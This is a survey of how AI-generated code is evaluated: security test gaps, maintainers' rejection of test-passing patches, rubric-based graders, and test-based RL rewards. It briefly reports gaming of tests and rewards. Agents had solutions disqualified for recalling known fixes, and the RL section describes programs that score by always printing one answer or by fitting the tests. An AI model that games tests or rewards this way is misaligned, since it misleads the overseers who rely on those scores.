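Functional tests mostly run a program on input that a cooperative user might give it. Security tests run it on input that an attacker might use to trigger a particular weakness. Researchers can also scan the code for known insecure patterns, but these scans miss many weaknesses. In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) report that a scanner found the targeted weakness in 18% of a set of programs written by GitHub Copilot, while manual inspection found it in 74%.

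A security score is informative only beside a functional one, because a program that does nothing has no security holes. The benchmark CWEval runs both functional and security tests on the same program. It has 119 short tasks in five programming languages, covering 31 types of weakness, and the task descriptions never mention security. Santos de Moura and colleagues had each of 32 models write 100 programs per task, 380,800 in all. They measured the gap between the share of programs that passed the functional tests and the share that passed both.

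Among the newest flagship models, the share of all programs that passed the functional tests but were insecure ranged from 13% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 28% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Gemini passed the functional tests 94% of the time, so about 30% of its working programs were insecure.

The gap can also stay nearly the same when models improve. It was about 31 points for Gemini 1.5 Pro in 2024, only slightly larger than for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But the older model passed the functional tests only 69% of the time, so about 44% of its working programs were insecure. The newer model writes many more working programs, and a smaller share of them are insecure.

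Models improved more on some types of weakness than on others. Two weaknesses, both involving passing on outside text without cleaning it first, remained in nearly all the working programs of almost every model. Some of the newest models also did worse on weaknesses that their predecessors had mostly avoided.

Security depended heavily on the programming language. One weakness in how programs check digital signatures appeared in 73% of working Go programs but only 4% of working Python programs, because the Python library forces the programmer to make the safe choice. The models tended to use the simplest approach that the language or the prompt offered, whether or not it was safe.

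Each CWEval task involves writing a single function, whereas Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Is Vibe Coding Safe?*, tested agents on whole repositories. They built their benchmark, SusVibes, from 186 features that human developers had first written insecurely and later fixed. For each feature, they removed the code and asked an agent to write it again. The original insecure version has to pass the functional tests and fail the security tests, and the fixed version has to pass both. This check confirms that the security tests detect something the functional tests miss.

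SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet passed the functional tests on 57.0% of the tasks, more than any other agent, but passed both the functional and the security tests on only 11.8%. About 79% of its working solutions were therefore insecure. One of them checked passwords correctly, but its response time varied in a way that an attacker could use to find out which usernames exist. An ordinary test checks only the answer, so it can't detect this.

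Later models have done better. The security company Endor Labs runs a leaderboard based on SusVibes, and *GPT-6 Astra on Codex* (Compagna, 2026) reports the leaderboard's results from September 2026. The last column is calculated from the other two.

| Agent and model | Passed functional tests | Passed functional and security tests | Functional passes without a security pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Fable 5.1 | 87.2% | 36.9% | 58% |
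| Codex, GPT-6 Astra | 82.1% | 34.1% | 58% |
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 73.7% | 32.4% | 56% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 67.6% | 20.1% | 70% |

The company disqualified solutions that an agent had copied or recalled from the known fix, 17 for Fable 5.1 and 38 for Opus 5. If it removed these only from the security score, the last column overstates how often those two models wrote insecure code. GPT-6 Astra had no disqualified solutions. It leads GPT-5.6 Sol by a wide margin but trails Fable 5.1 by only 2.8 points on the combined score. Endor Labs' *Agent Security League* reports that the combined score from a single run typically varies by about 3.4 points on a sample of 20 tasks, and recommends allowing for an error of 2 to 3 points on the full benchmark. The order of the top two is therefore uncertain.

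These percentages do not describe ordinary code, because a human developer got every task in SusVibes wrong, which makes a model unusually likely to get it wrong too. The choice of tasks matters a lot. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the gap between functional and combined scores was 13 points on CWEval and 47.5 points on the repository tasks.

Security tests can also be too narrow, so Zhao and colleagues checked all of theirs by hand and rewrote those that required details of the developers' own fix. Endor Labs still found some tasks too strict and excluded them from its scores.

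### Combining the scores

Reporting each quality separately is simplest, but it doesn't show whether the same programs have both qualities. If 80% of a model's programs work and 80% are secure, the share that work and are secure could be from 60% to 80%.

A joint score counts only programs that pass both functional and security tests, which is usually what a user needs. COFFE's efficient@k does the same for correctness and speed. But a joint score doesn't show why programs fail. Zhao and colleagues asked SWE-agent with Claude 4 Sonnet to identify likely security risks before writing any code. The joint score rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, even though the share of solutions that worked fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation* (2026) therefore uses the joint score as its main result and reports the separate scores to show whether improving security reduced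 functional correctness.

Some papers also report the share of working programs that are secure. *Functional and Secure Code Generation with Task Vectors* (2026) includes such a score alongside its joint score. This score is useful to someone who has already tested that a program works, but it doesn't measure how often programs work. On SusVibes, 36% of SWE-agent's working solutions with Gemini 2.5 Pro were secure, compared with 21% with Claude 4 Sonnet. Yet Claude produced nearly twice as many solutions that were both working and secure, because it solved three times as many tasks.

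The percentage of working programs that are secure can rise while the number of programs that are both working and secure falls. *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution* (2026) tested ways of giving models security requirements on BaxBench, a benchmark that runs attacks against generated web backends. In one set of runs without a security reminder, 18 of the 24 working programs were secure (75%). With a reminder written to match the tests, 16 of 19 were secure (84%).

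A weighted sum combines everything into one number. RAL-Bench's score for qualities other than functional correctness is

$$0.36M+0.24S+0.16R+0.12E+0.12U,$$

where $M$ is maintainability, $S$ is security, $R$ is robustness, $E$ is speed and $U$ is the use of memory and processor time. Pan and colleagues based the weights on a survey in which experts ranked the importance of such qualities. By this measure, GPT-3.5-Turbo scores 55.1% and Gemini 3 Pro scores 50.6%, although Gemini passed 43.9% of the functional tests and GPT-3.5-Turbo only 29.8%.

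The largest part of GPT-3.5-Turbo's lead comes from security, which RAL-Bench measures by scanning the code for serious problems. Code in which the scan finds none gets full marks, worth 24 of the 100 points, even if it does nothing useful. The scale is also hard to interpret because code as maintainable as the original project gets only half marks for maintainability, so the original project would score only 82% overall.

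With equal weights, GPT-3.5-Turbo's lead shrinks from 4.5 points to 0.4. Pan and colleagues found that using equal weights or leaving out any one quality hardly changed the overall ranking of the 16 models. Replacing the scores with ranks before combining them changed the overall ranking much more, and its correlation with the original was only 0.64. Most of these versions still give credit to applications that don't work, so a stable ranking doesn't show that the sum measures the right thing. Researchers could remove that credit by scoring the other qualities only for applications that pass every functional test, but no model passed even 45% of those tests on average, so few applications might be left to score.

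## Whether maintainers would accept the code

Most shared software projects have maintainers, developers who decide which changes go into the code. A maintainer usually reads a change before merging it and may ask for revisions. Maintainers expect a fix to work, but also to follow the project's conventions and be easy for others to understand. Researchers have compared maintainers' decisions with test results to see how often a patch that passes the tests is ready to use.

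### METR's review of SWE-bench patches

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a comparison of this kind for SWE-bench Verified. It recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn (a machine learning library), one from Sphinx (a documentation tool) and one from pytest (a testing tool). They reviewed 296 patches written by AI agents and 47 of the original human fixes, which the projects had merged years earlier. The three projects account for 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks.

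The AI patches came from earlier runs by Epoch AI with five models: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Claude 4 Opus, GPT-5 and Claude 4.5 Sonnet. Of the 296 patches, 265 had passed the benchmark's tests. METR used the 31 that failed for a separate check. In the main comparison, METR assumed that maintainers would reject every patch that failed the tests.

The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, in private copies of the projects restored to their state at the time of each issue. METR told them that the patches had passed tests, but not who or what had written them. It also asked them not to reject a patch for adding no tests of its own, because the agents had not been told to write any. The maintainers accepted each patch or requested changes, gave their main reason, and estimated how close the patch was to being ready to merge.

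### Adjusting for strict reviewers

The maintainers accepted only 68% of the human patches, although the projects had merged all of them. On average, however, they rated the human patches 90% ready, and they rated about 85% of them at least 80% ready, so much of the disagreement was about minor remaining changes.

A strict reviewer will reject some good AI patches for the same reasons. To allow for this, METR divided the acceptance rate for AI patches by the rate for human patches:

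$$\text{adjusted merge rate}=\frac{\text{share of AI patches accepted}}{0.68}.$$

If maintainers accept 34% of a model's patches, its adjusted merge rate is 50%. The test scores need no adjustment, because all the human patches pass the tests.

Before the adjustment, the average test score was 34.9 percentage points above the average merge rate. Afterwards the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. These two gaps imply the following approximate averages for the five models:

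| | Passed the tests | Accepted by maintainers | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadjusted | 58% | 23% | 35 points |
| Adjusted | 58% | 23% ÷ 0.68 = 34% | 24 points |

By these figures, maintainers rejected about 60% of the AI patches that had passed the tests, or about 42% after the adjustment. METR says maintainers would not merge roughly half of these patches, even allowing for noise in the reviews.

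The baseline is uncertain because it comes from only 47 patches, and METR's standard error doesn't include this uncertainty. A 95% interval for the baseline is about 55% to 81%, which would put the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. The gap would disappear only if the true baseline were about 40%, so the main finding doesn't depend on the exact figure.

Dividing by the baseline also assumes that the only mistake reviewers make is rejecting good patches. If they sometimes accept a bad patch, the adjusted merge rate is too high. But maintainers may have recognised some human patches from the project's history and judged them more leniently, which would raise the baseline and make the adjusted rate for AI patches too low.

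METR also tried a looser standard, counting a patch as successful if it passed the tests and a maintainer rated it at least 80% of the way to being ready. The unadjusted gap fell from 34.9 to 23.8 points, so about a third of the original gap came from patches that needed only a little more work.

### Why maintainers rejected patches

METR sorted the rejections by their main reason. One category, core functionality failure, covers patches that have bugs or don't properly fix the issue. Another covers patches that fix the issue but break something else in the project. In both cases the code is functionally wrong and the tests didn't detect it.

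Maintainers may also reject a patch that does exactly what the issue asks because its code is needlessly long or ignores the project's standards. Such a patch would pass even a perfect correctness test. METR's rejections include these code quality problems, so the 24-point gap is not an estimate of how many wrong patches pass the tests. Studies that used extra tests to look for wrong patches estimated that roughly 11% to 20% of the patches accepted on SWE-bench Verified are wrong.

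The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* quotes METR as saying that functional errors still made up "a meaningful chunk" of the rejections. But the maintainers could not run the projects' tests, so they had to judge correctness largely by reading the code, and some of their judgements may be wrong.

The reasons maintainers rejected passing patches changed from model to model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found core functionality failures in more of its passing patches. The merge rate hardly rose with Claude 4 Opus. Many patches that would previously have failed the tests now passed and were rejected only for code quality. Claude 4.5 Sonnet mainly improved code quality, and GPT-5 did much worse on code quality than the Anthropic models.

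This could affect how models rank. METR estimated each model's time horizon, the length of task at which the model has a 50% success rate. Task length is measured by how long the task takes a person.

| Model | Patches that passed the tests | Time horizon by tests | Time horizon by maintainers' decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | 4 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | 31 minutes | 6 minutes |
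| Claude 4 Opus | 60 | 35 minutes | 4 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 61 | 39 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 63 | 50 minutes | 8 minutes |

GPT-5 ranks second when graded by the tests but ties for last when graded by the maintainers' decisions. The exact times are unreliable because SWE-bench tasks cover a narrow range of lengths and METR had to extrapolate beyond it. METR considers the large difference between the two columns its most robust finding from this analysis.

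### Good patches that the tests rejected

The main comparison assumes that maintainers would never accept a patch that fails the tests. METR checked this assumption with the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues. A valid patch had failed the tests for only one of the 27 issues (3.7%), and correcting for that rate gave similar results.

OpenAI's audit covered only tasks that o3 often failed, so its finding that 59.4% of them were flawed doesn't necessarily conflict with this. The flawed tasks it found make up about 16% of the full benchmark.

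OpenAI's reviewers asked whether a task or its tests were flawed, while METR's maintainers judged particular patches. A patch that fails an unfair test can still contain a real bug. If the tests reject a working patch that is too badly written to merge, METR would not count the rejection as a mistake.

The estimate of one issue in 27 is also very imprecise, with a 95% interval from about 0.1% to 19%. METR also did not choose the 31 patches at random. The check suggests that unfair rejections don't explain METR's main result, but it can't show that they are rare across the benchmark.

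### How far METR's result extends

METR does not claim that the models could not write acceptable code. Each agent had one attempt and never saw a reviewer's comments, whereas human developers usually revise their work after a review. METR tested only one agent setup, and better instructions might have fixed many of the code quality problems.

The reviews also differed from ordinary ones because the issues were old and the maintainers worked without continuous integration, the automatic tests and style checks that a project runs on each proposed change. These checks could have exposed faults that the maintainers missed.

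The gap appeared in all three projects, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. Sphinx and pytest had one reviewer each, so the differences may reflect how strict those reviewers were as much as the projects' standards.

METR found only weak evidence that the adjusted merge rate was rising more slowly than the test score. The estimated difference was 9.6 points a year, with a standard error of 5.5. When METR used only the models that had been the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points, with a standard error of 12.1. For scikit-learn alone, the merge rate rose faster than the test score, though this estimate was also noisy.

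The newest model in the study, Claude 4.5 Sonnet, dates from September 2025, and models have improved greatly since. The Decoder reports that study co-author Joel Becker expects even a tenfold performance gap to close quickly, because AI capabilities double every three to six months. At that pace, a model would make up a sevenfold difference in time horizon in about 8 to 17 months. But its test-based horizon would grow too, so test scores could still overstate how much of its work is ready to merge.

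### An earlier study of larger changes

METR's *Research Update* (2025) describes a smaller study from August 2025. An agent using Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks, 15 from the JavaScript library stdlib and 3 from the Python testing tool Hypothesis. The original developers had spent an average of 1.3 hours on each task.

The agent's code passed the developers' tests 38% of the time, with a margin of error of 19 points. METR's researchers then reviewed one attempt for each of 15 tasks. Four of the attempts had passed the tests, but none was ready to merge.

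| Problem | Attempts that passed the tests (4) | Attempts that failed the tests (11) |
|---|---|---|
| Core functionality missing or wrong | 1 | 11 |
| Too few tests written by the agent | 4 | 10 |
| Missing or inadequate documentation | 3 | 8 of the 9 that needed it |
| Formatting or similar faults | 3 | 8 |
| Other code quality problems | 2 | 7 |

Attempts that passed the tests had nearly as many problems outside core functionality as attempts that failed. In this small sample, passing was weak evidence that the rest of the work was finished.

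One task was to write a function that cuts a piece out of a text without splitting characters such as emoji. The agent's function worked as well as the human one, but it was longer, checked its inputs unnecessarily and did not use the library's existing function for counting such characters. The agent also wrote too few tests and left faults in the documentation and formatting. METR estimated that a person would need 15 minutes to finish the job. The average estimate was 26 minutes for the four attempts that passed the tests and 42 minutes for all 15. These estimates are rough, but they suggest that even a patch that isn't ready to merge can save a developer time.

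The result looks harsher than the later study's, partly because the work was harder. The human changes averaged more than 500 lines, compared with about 17 in the SWE-bench sample, and the agent also had to write tests and documentation. Both projects have unusually high standards. METR's own staff reviewed the agent's code, and they had no baseline for how often they would have rejected human code that had been merged.

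Four passing attempts are also too few for a precise estimate. If each attempt had a 40% chance of acceptance, about the unadjusted average in the 2026 study, reviewers would reject all four about 13% of the time.

### Building a maintainer's standards into the grader

Human review is slow and expensive, so it is hard to repeat for every new model. Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, has tried to automate it with its FrontierCode benchmark. The first version has 150 tasks from 36 open-source projects (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026, *Introducing FrontierCode*). More than 20 maintainers of these projects wrote the tasks and grading criteria, and spent over 40 hours on each task.

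The grader combines several kinds of check:

| What it checks | How |
|---|---|
| The change solves the problem | It runs hidden tests |
| The rest of the project still works and meets its style rules | It runs the project's own commands |
| The agent wrote useful tests | It runs them on the original code, where they must fail |
| The change is no larger than necessary | It limits which files and how many lines the agent may change |
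| The code is readable and follows the project's conventions | A language model reviews it against written instructions |

For open-ended tasks, a language model can first adapt the hidden tests to the names or error messages that the agent chose. This addresses narrow tests, but the model may also loosen a test that the patch should have failed.

Some criteria are blockers, which a maintainer would insist on before merging. The rest, such as minor points of style, only affect the score. If a patch fails any blocker, it scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the criteria it meets:

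$$\text{score}=B\times\frac{\sum_k w_k r_k}{\sum_k w_k}.$$

Here $B$ is 1 if the patch clears every blocker and 0 otherwise, $w_k$ is the weight of criterion $k$, and $r_k$ is 1 if the patch meets that criterion and 0 otherwise. A patch that clears every blocker and meets criteria worth 70% of the weight scores 70%, but one that meets criteria worth 95% scores zero if it fails a single blocker.

A blocker can concern how the code is written rather than what the program does. In one C++ task, the agent had to create a function for printing warnings and use it throughout the project. For warnings of several lines, Claude Opus 4.8 used the new function for the first line and printed the others directly to the error output. The user would see the same text either way, but if someone later changed where the function sends its warnings, only the first line would go to the new place. The patch therefore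 fails a blocker, although another maintainer might have merged it and fixed the detail afterwards.

### FrontierCode 2.0

Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) largely keeps this grading method but makes the tasks harder. Compared with version 1.1, the tasks come from 55% more projects and include 43% more blockers, and the reference solutions change 89% more lines.

The new version also puts more weight on thoroughness, meaning whether an agent meets requirements that the prompt doesn't state but that it could infer from the code. If the prompt reports a bug in one place and the same bug exists in a similar piece of code, a thorough agent fixes both. OpenAI's auditors counted some tests of unstated behaviour as unfair, while Cognition includes such requirements on purpose. Their fairness depends on whether a competent contributor could have worked them out, which the maintainers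 who wrote each task had to judge.

Anthropic announced Claude Fable 5.2 in November (*Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The model's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, reports a FrontierCode 2.0 score of 49.1%, the highest of the five models it compares. The table shows this score beside earlier results.

| Model | FrontierCode 2.0 | FrontierCode 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 49.1% | – |
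| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 32.4% | 50.9% |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% |
| SWE-2 | 23.9% | 50.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% |

A score of 49.1% is not the share of the model's patches that maintainers would merge. A patch that clears every blocker can still lose points on the other criteria, so at least 49.1% of the patches must have cleared every blocker. For example, if those patches scored 85% on average, they would make up about 58% of the total.

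A FrontierCode score also doesn't measure how much tests alone overstate a model's ability. Its tasks are different from SWE-bench's and harder, so a model may score lower on FrontierCode even if its code is just as clean. METR graded the same patches in two ways, so the difference in its results came from the grading.

### Whether the grader agrees with human reviewers

While writing FrontierCode's criteria, each author tried to get a passing score with a deliberately wrong or incomplete solution, then wrote a valid solution that differed from the reference to see whether the grader would reject it. Each author also wrote four solutions of varying quality to check that the scores were suitably spread out. A Cognition researcher reviewed every task, and researchers solved some themselves.

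Lu and colleagues also report an 81% improvement in accuracy, based on an analysis of agents' attempts. It is unclear what this figure measures, because they describe it in one place as a lower false positive rate than SWE-bench Pro's and in another as fewer false positives and false negatives than other leading benchmarks.

FrontierCode does not report a comparison like METR's, in which maintainers who hadn't written the criteria reviewed patches without knowing their source or score. It also gives no human baseline. METR's maintainers rejected about a third of the human patches that their projects had merged, and FrontierCode's blockers might also reject many merged changes. If human contributors scored 68%, a model that scored 49.1% would be at 72% of the human level.

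In 80% of FrontierCode 2.0 tasks, the reference solution differs from the change that the project originally merged, and Cognition says its reviews often found subtle edge cases in the originals. Some of those originals might therefore fail the benchmark's own criteria.

Outsiders can't easily check FrontierCode's grades, because Cognition keeps the tasks private so that models can't train on them. Ganhotra argues that no leaderboard should be trusted without a public audit trail, including the hidden requirements that the tests assume. Publishing FrontierCode's hidden requirements would reveal much of what it measures. An independent auditor with private access could still compare a sample of its grades with blind human reviews.

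Independent checks would be especially useful because Cognition also competes on its own benchmark. Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) promoted the company's SWE-2 model using its FrontierCode 1.1 score, which was within a point of Claude Fable 5.1's. The results on version 2.0 show no obvious favouritism. SWE-2's score fell by 26.1 points, almost the same as the 26.5-point fall for Kimi K3, the model Cognition built it from.

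## Test results as a training reward

Developers also use tests to train models. In reinforcement learning from unit tests, the model writes several programs for the same problem, a harness runs the tests on them, and the training software adjusts the model to make programs like the higher-scoring ones more likely. Training requires a single number for each program, called the reward, so developers must choose how to turn test results into a score, as benchmark designers do.

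The binary reward is 1 if a program passes every test and 0 otherwise, which is strict accuracy for one program. The pass-rate reward is the fraction of tests passed, which is the test case average for one program. The choice between them affects only the reported score in a benchmark, but in training it affects which programs the model learns to write.

### From rewards to changes in the model

A common training method is GRPO, or group relative policy optimization. It samples a group of programs for one problem and compares each program's reward with the group's average. The result is the program's advantage:

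$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma},$$

where $r_i$ is the reward of program $i$, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. A training step makes programs with positive advantages more likely and programs with negative advantages less likely. The larger the advantage, the stronger the push. Each step changes the model only slightly, so a training run repeats the process hundreds of times with new programs.

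If every program in a group earns the same reward, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that group. With a binary reward, this happens whenever all the programs fail or all pass. If each program has a 1% chance of solving a problem, all the programs in a group of 16 will fail about 85% of the time.

### A group of four with no full pass

Suppose a model writes four programs for a problem with ten tests, and none passes them all.

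| Program | Tests passed | Binary reward | Advantage | Pass-rate reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 1.73 |
| B | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.58 |
| C | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.58 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.58 |

The binary rewards are all zero, so the model learns nothing from them. The pass rates have a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.173. Program A's pass rate is 0.3 above the mean, so its advantage is 0.3/0.173, or 1.73, and the others each get −0.58.

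Training on the pass rate helps only if programs that pass more tests are better starting points. Suppose program A always prints NO, which is the right answer to half the tests, while program B uses the right algorithm but passes fewer tests because of one small mistake in its last line. Training then makes A more likely and B less likely, even though B is nearly correct.

Dividing by the standard deviation also hides how few tests A passed. If A had passed all ten tests and the others none, the advantages would again be 1.73 and −0.58. Another method, RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out), subtracts the average reward of the other programs without dividing, so A's advantage is 0.4 here and would be 1 if A passed all ten tests and the others none.

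### A controlled comparison

In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained models with each reward and kept everything else the same. They used three models with 4 to 7 billion parameters and 3,521 training problems from LiveCodeBench and the similar LeetCodeDataset. Each run had 768 steps, with 64 problems per step and 16 programs per problem, or about 786,000 programs in all. They tested the trained models on 403 newer problems.

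| Model and method | Pass@1, binary | Pass@1, pass rate | Pass@16, binary | Pass@16, pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% | 40.9% | 57.6% | 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% | 40.8% | 58.8% | 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% | 44.2% | 59.1% | 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% | 22.8% | 30.5% | 28.8% |

The pass-rate reward did not reliably improve the final results. Pass@1 was nearly the same in three of the four comparisons and 2.2 points higher with the binary reward in the other. Pass@16 was about 2 points higher with the binary reward in every comparison.

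These differences are small. For the DeepSeek model trained with GRPO, the binary version solved 15 test problems that the pass-rate version missed, and missed 8 that the pass-rate version solved. That split could easily be due to chance. The paper reports only one result for each combination, so it is stronger evidence that the pass-rate reward brought no clear gain than that the binary reward is better.

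Under GRPO, the DeepSeek model learned faster at first with the pass-rate reward than with the binary one, but the binary version caught up. The early lead was much smaller under RLOO. Li and colleagues suggest that when few programs pass every test, GRPO's division by the standard deviation amplifies the advantages of partly correct programs, as it does for program A above.

The DeepSeek model also learned to solve almost the same problems with either reward. After training with GRPO, both versions solved 2,650 of the training problems at least once, and neither solved another 774. Each version solved about half of the remaining 97, which the other failed.

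*Magistral* (2025), Mistral's report on its reasoning models, describes a similar result. Training with the pass rate was faster and discarded a third as much data, because fewer groups had identical rewards. But after 250 steps, the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench than one trained with the binary reward.

### Why partial credit can cancel out

Among groups in which the rewards differed, 77.5% had at least three different pass rates. This rules out the explanation that programs tend to pass or fail all their tests together, so that the pass rate adds little information. The pass-rate reward gave the model plenty of feedback, so Li and colleagues examined whether that feedback moved the model towards correct programs.

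A gradient is the direction in which a training step changes the model's parameters. To test whether the gradients moved the model toward correct programs, the researchers chose 392 problems for which none of the model's 16 programs had passed every test. They got a correct program for each problem from a stronger model, DeepSeek-R1. They then took one small training step on the 16 failed programs and measured whether the model had become more likely to generate the correct one.

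A training step on a group of failed programs hardly changed the probability of the correct program. The step raised that probability noticeably more when the group also included a rewritten version of the correct program. Measuring each failed program's effect separately showed why the combined effect was so weak. In many groups, training on some failed programs made the correct program more likely and training on others made it less likely, so the effects largely cancelled out.

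One problem asks for a grid in which each entry is the product of all the other numbers in the original grid, modulo 12,345. One program multiplies all the numbers together and then divides by each in turn. It passes 84% of the tests but runs out of time on large grids because the product becomes enormous. Another program is closer to an efficient solution but contains a logical error and passes fewer tests. The pass-rate reward pushes the model towards the first program and away from the second.

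To see how common this was, the researchers asked DeepSeek-R1 to compare each failed program with the correct one. They counted a program as helpful if it was close to the correct solution and could plausibly be fixed with a small change. They counted it as harmful if it used a different algorithm, relied on guesswork, was tailored to the tests or was too slow. Of the 392 groups, 318 contained both kinds of program, and in 116 of those 318 (36.5%) the best-scoring harmful program passed more tests than the best-scoring helpful one.

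In the other 63.5%, the best helpful program scored at least as well, so the pass rate carries some information about how close a program is to being correct. But it is often misleading. In 57.4% of all groups, training would have made at least one harmful program more likely and at least one helpful program less likely.

The second figure depends heavily on the judge. It fell as low as 21.5% with other instructions or with GPT-5.4 as the judge, while the 36.5% figure varied only between 28.8% and 37.4%. The labels and the gradient measurements also compare each program with a single correct solution. A program that uses a different algorithm could be a step towards another valid solution, so some programs labelled harmful may have been useful.

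Li and colleagues also tried two ways to improve the pass-rate reward for the DeepSeek model under GRPO. One gave more weight to tests that were difficult for three models, and the trained model scored 40.4% on pass@1 and 55.3% on pass@16. The other used the pass rate for the first 256 steps and the binary reward for the rest, and the model scored 40.6% and 57.8%. Neither was clearly better than the binary reward alone, which gave 40.6% and 57.6%.

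The researchers tried RLOO on only one model and didn't tune the training settings separately for each reward. Their weighted reward only approximates another team's method, whose details are not fully public. All the problems were contest-style Python tasks, so the results may not apply to agents that edit repositories.

### Where partial credit has helped

Su, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *Klear-Reasoner*, used partial credit to train an 8-billion-parameter model on contest problems. They chose a pass-rate reward because a binary reward treats a program that fails only on corner cases as entirely wrong. To reduce noise from weak or faulty tests, they first removed problems with fewer than 16 tests and problems that a stronger model could not solve often enough. Reinforcement learning on mathematics and then on code raised the model's score on LiveCodeBench v5 from 58.5% to 61.6%. That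 gain alone doesn't show that partial credit worked better than a binary reward would have.

Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RefineRL*, compared the two kinds of reward directly and found a clear benefit from partial credit. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model to solve contest problems and to revise its own programs. Their reward is

$$\left(\frac{k}{m}\right)^2,$$

where $m$ is the number of tests and $k$ is the number passed before the first failure. A program that passes five of ten tests and fails the sixth earns 0.25, whatever it does on the last four. A program that fails the first test earns nothing, even if it would pass the other nine. Squaring makes the later tests worth more than the early ones.

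| Reward | LiveCodeBench v5 | LiveCodeBench v6 |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 62.7% | 55.2% |
| Binary | 64.2% | 55.4% |
| Linear partial credit | 68.2% | 59.9% |
| Squared partial credit | 70.4% | 61.6% |

The binary reward barely improved the model, while squared partial credit added 6 to 8 points. The two test sets have only 167 and 175 problems, but the rewards rank in the same order on both. This result conflicts with Li and colleagues' result for Qwen3-4B. The two studies differed in their training problems, training data and form of partial credit, and no experiment has separated the effects of these differences.

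Fu and colleagues argue that their reward discourages programs that pass only the early tests. The reward also gives less credit for a constant answer than the pass rate does, because a program that always prints NO earns nothing after the first test whose answer is YES. But the reward depends on test order, so a nearly correct program can lose most of its credit by failing an early test.

Weighting all tests equally can misdirect training when most of them are easy. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, tested an 8-billion-parameter model on TACO problems before training. On 53% of the problems, more than 90% of the tests were easy, meaning that over 80% of the model's programs passed each one. If a suite has nine easy tests and one hard one, passing two more easy tests raises the reward more than passing the hard one. In their experiments on Codeforces problems, the model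 trained with the plain pass-rate reward ended up scoring lower than the one trained with the binary reward.

Wang and colleagues therefore reduce the weight of a test if many programs pass it or if many other tests have a similar pass rate. They recalculate the weights as the model improves and add a separate reward for passing the whole suite. This combination beat the binary reward, and the paper reports gains in pass@1 of up to 8.83 points. Li and colleagues' weighted reward had neither the changing weights nor the separate reward for a full pass.

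The strongest case for partial credit comes from problems that a model never solves. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) invented a small programming language, so the model could not have seen programs written in it. They based the language on Manufactoria, a 2010 game about building factories that sort robots. In one family of problems, the program must accept a robot only if its coloured tape contains a given sequence. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved none of these problems in 128 attempts at each.

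With the binary reward, the model made no progress because it never had a success to learn from. With the pass-rate reward, it improved for about 100 steps and then stalled, with fewer than 0.01% of its programs passing every test. Sun and colleagues then started from a model trained briefly on the pass rate and switched to the binary reward. For about 450 steps, fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test. The success rate then rose abruptly, and the model eventually solved nearly all of the 100 test problems.

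Li and colleagues tried a similar switch and gained almost nothing, but their model needed it much less. When trained with the binary reward alone, it solved about three quarters of the training problems at least once, so it had many full passes to learn from. The Manufactoria problems also share one strategy, so a model that discovers that strategy can solve the whole family. Partial credit may therefore be most useful for reaching the first successes, after which training can switch to the binary reward.

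*SecureCodeRL* (Sijwali and Saha, 2026) goes further and gives credit before a program passes any test. A program earns 0.2 for valid syntax, 0.4 for running without an error and 0.6 for printing anything. A program that runs but doesn't print its answer therefore earns more than one that can't run, but arbitrary output also earns most of the reward. The best model passed at least one test on only one of 20 problems, and Sijwali and Saha didn't compare it with a model trained on the binary reward, so the benefit is unproven.

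### Partial credit for changes to a repository

The pass-rate reward has a further problem in repository tasks, where most tests pass before the agent does anything. In *CodeLift*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on such tasks and found that its performance soon collapsed under this reward. The average penalty for breaking existing features was 3.71 times the average reward for making progress on the requested change, and 58.3% of the positive advantages went to patches that left the pass rate unchanged. Training therefore favored patches that made no progress over patches that risked breaking something.

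The paper's own method, CodeLift, calculates new test weights from the patches in each group. It counts tests that pass and fail on exactly the same patches as one test, and patches with identical test results as one patch. It then weights each distinct test by the share of distinct patches that fail it.

Suppose a suite has 100 tests and the agent writes three patches. The first passes all the tests, the second fails only the hardest one, and the third fails that test and four others. The pass-rate rewards are 1.00, 0.99 and 0.95. CodeLift gives no weight to the 95 tests that every patch passes. It gives the group of four tests a weight of 1/3 because one of the three patches fails it, and the hardest test a weight of 2/3 because two patches fail it. The rewards become 1, 0.33 and 0.

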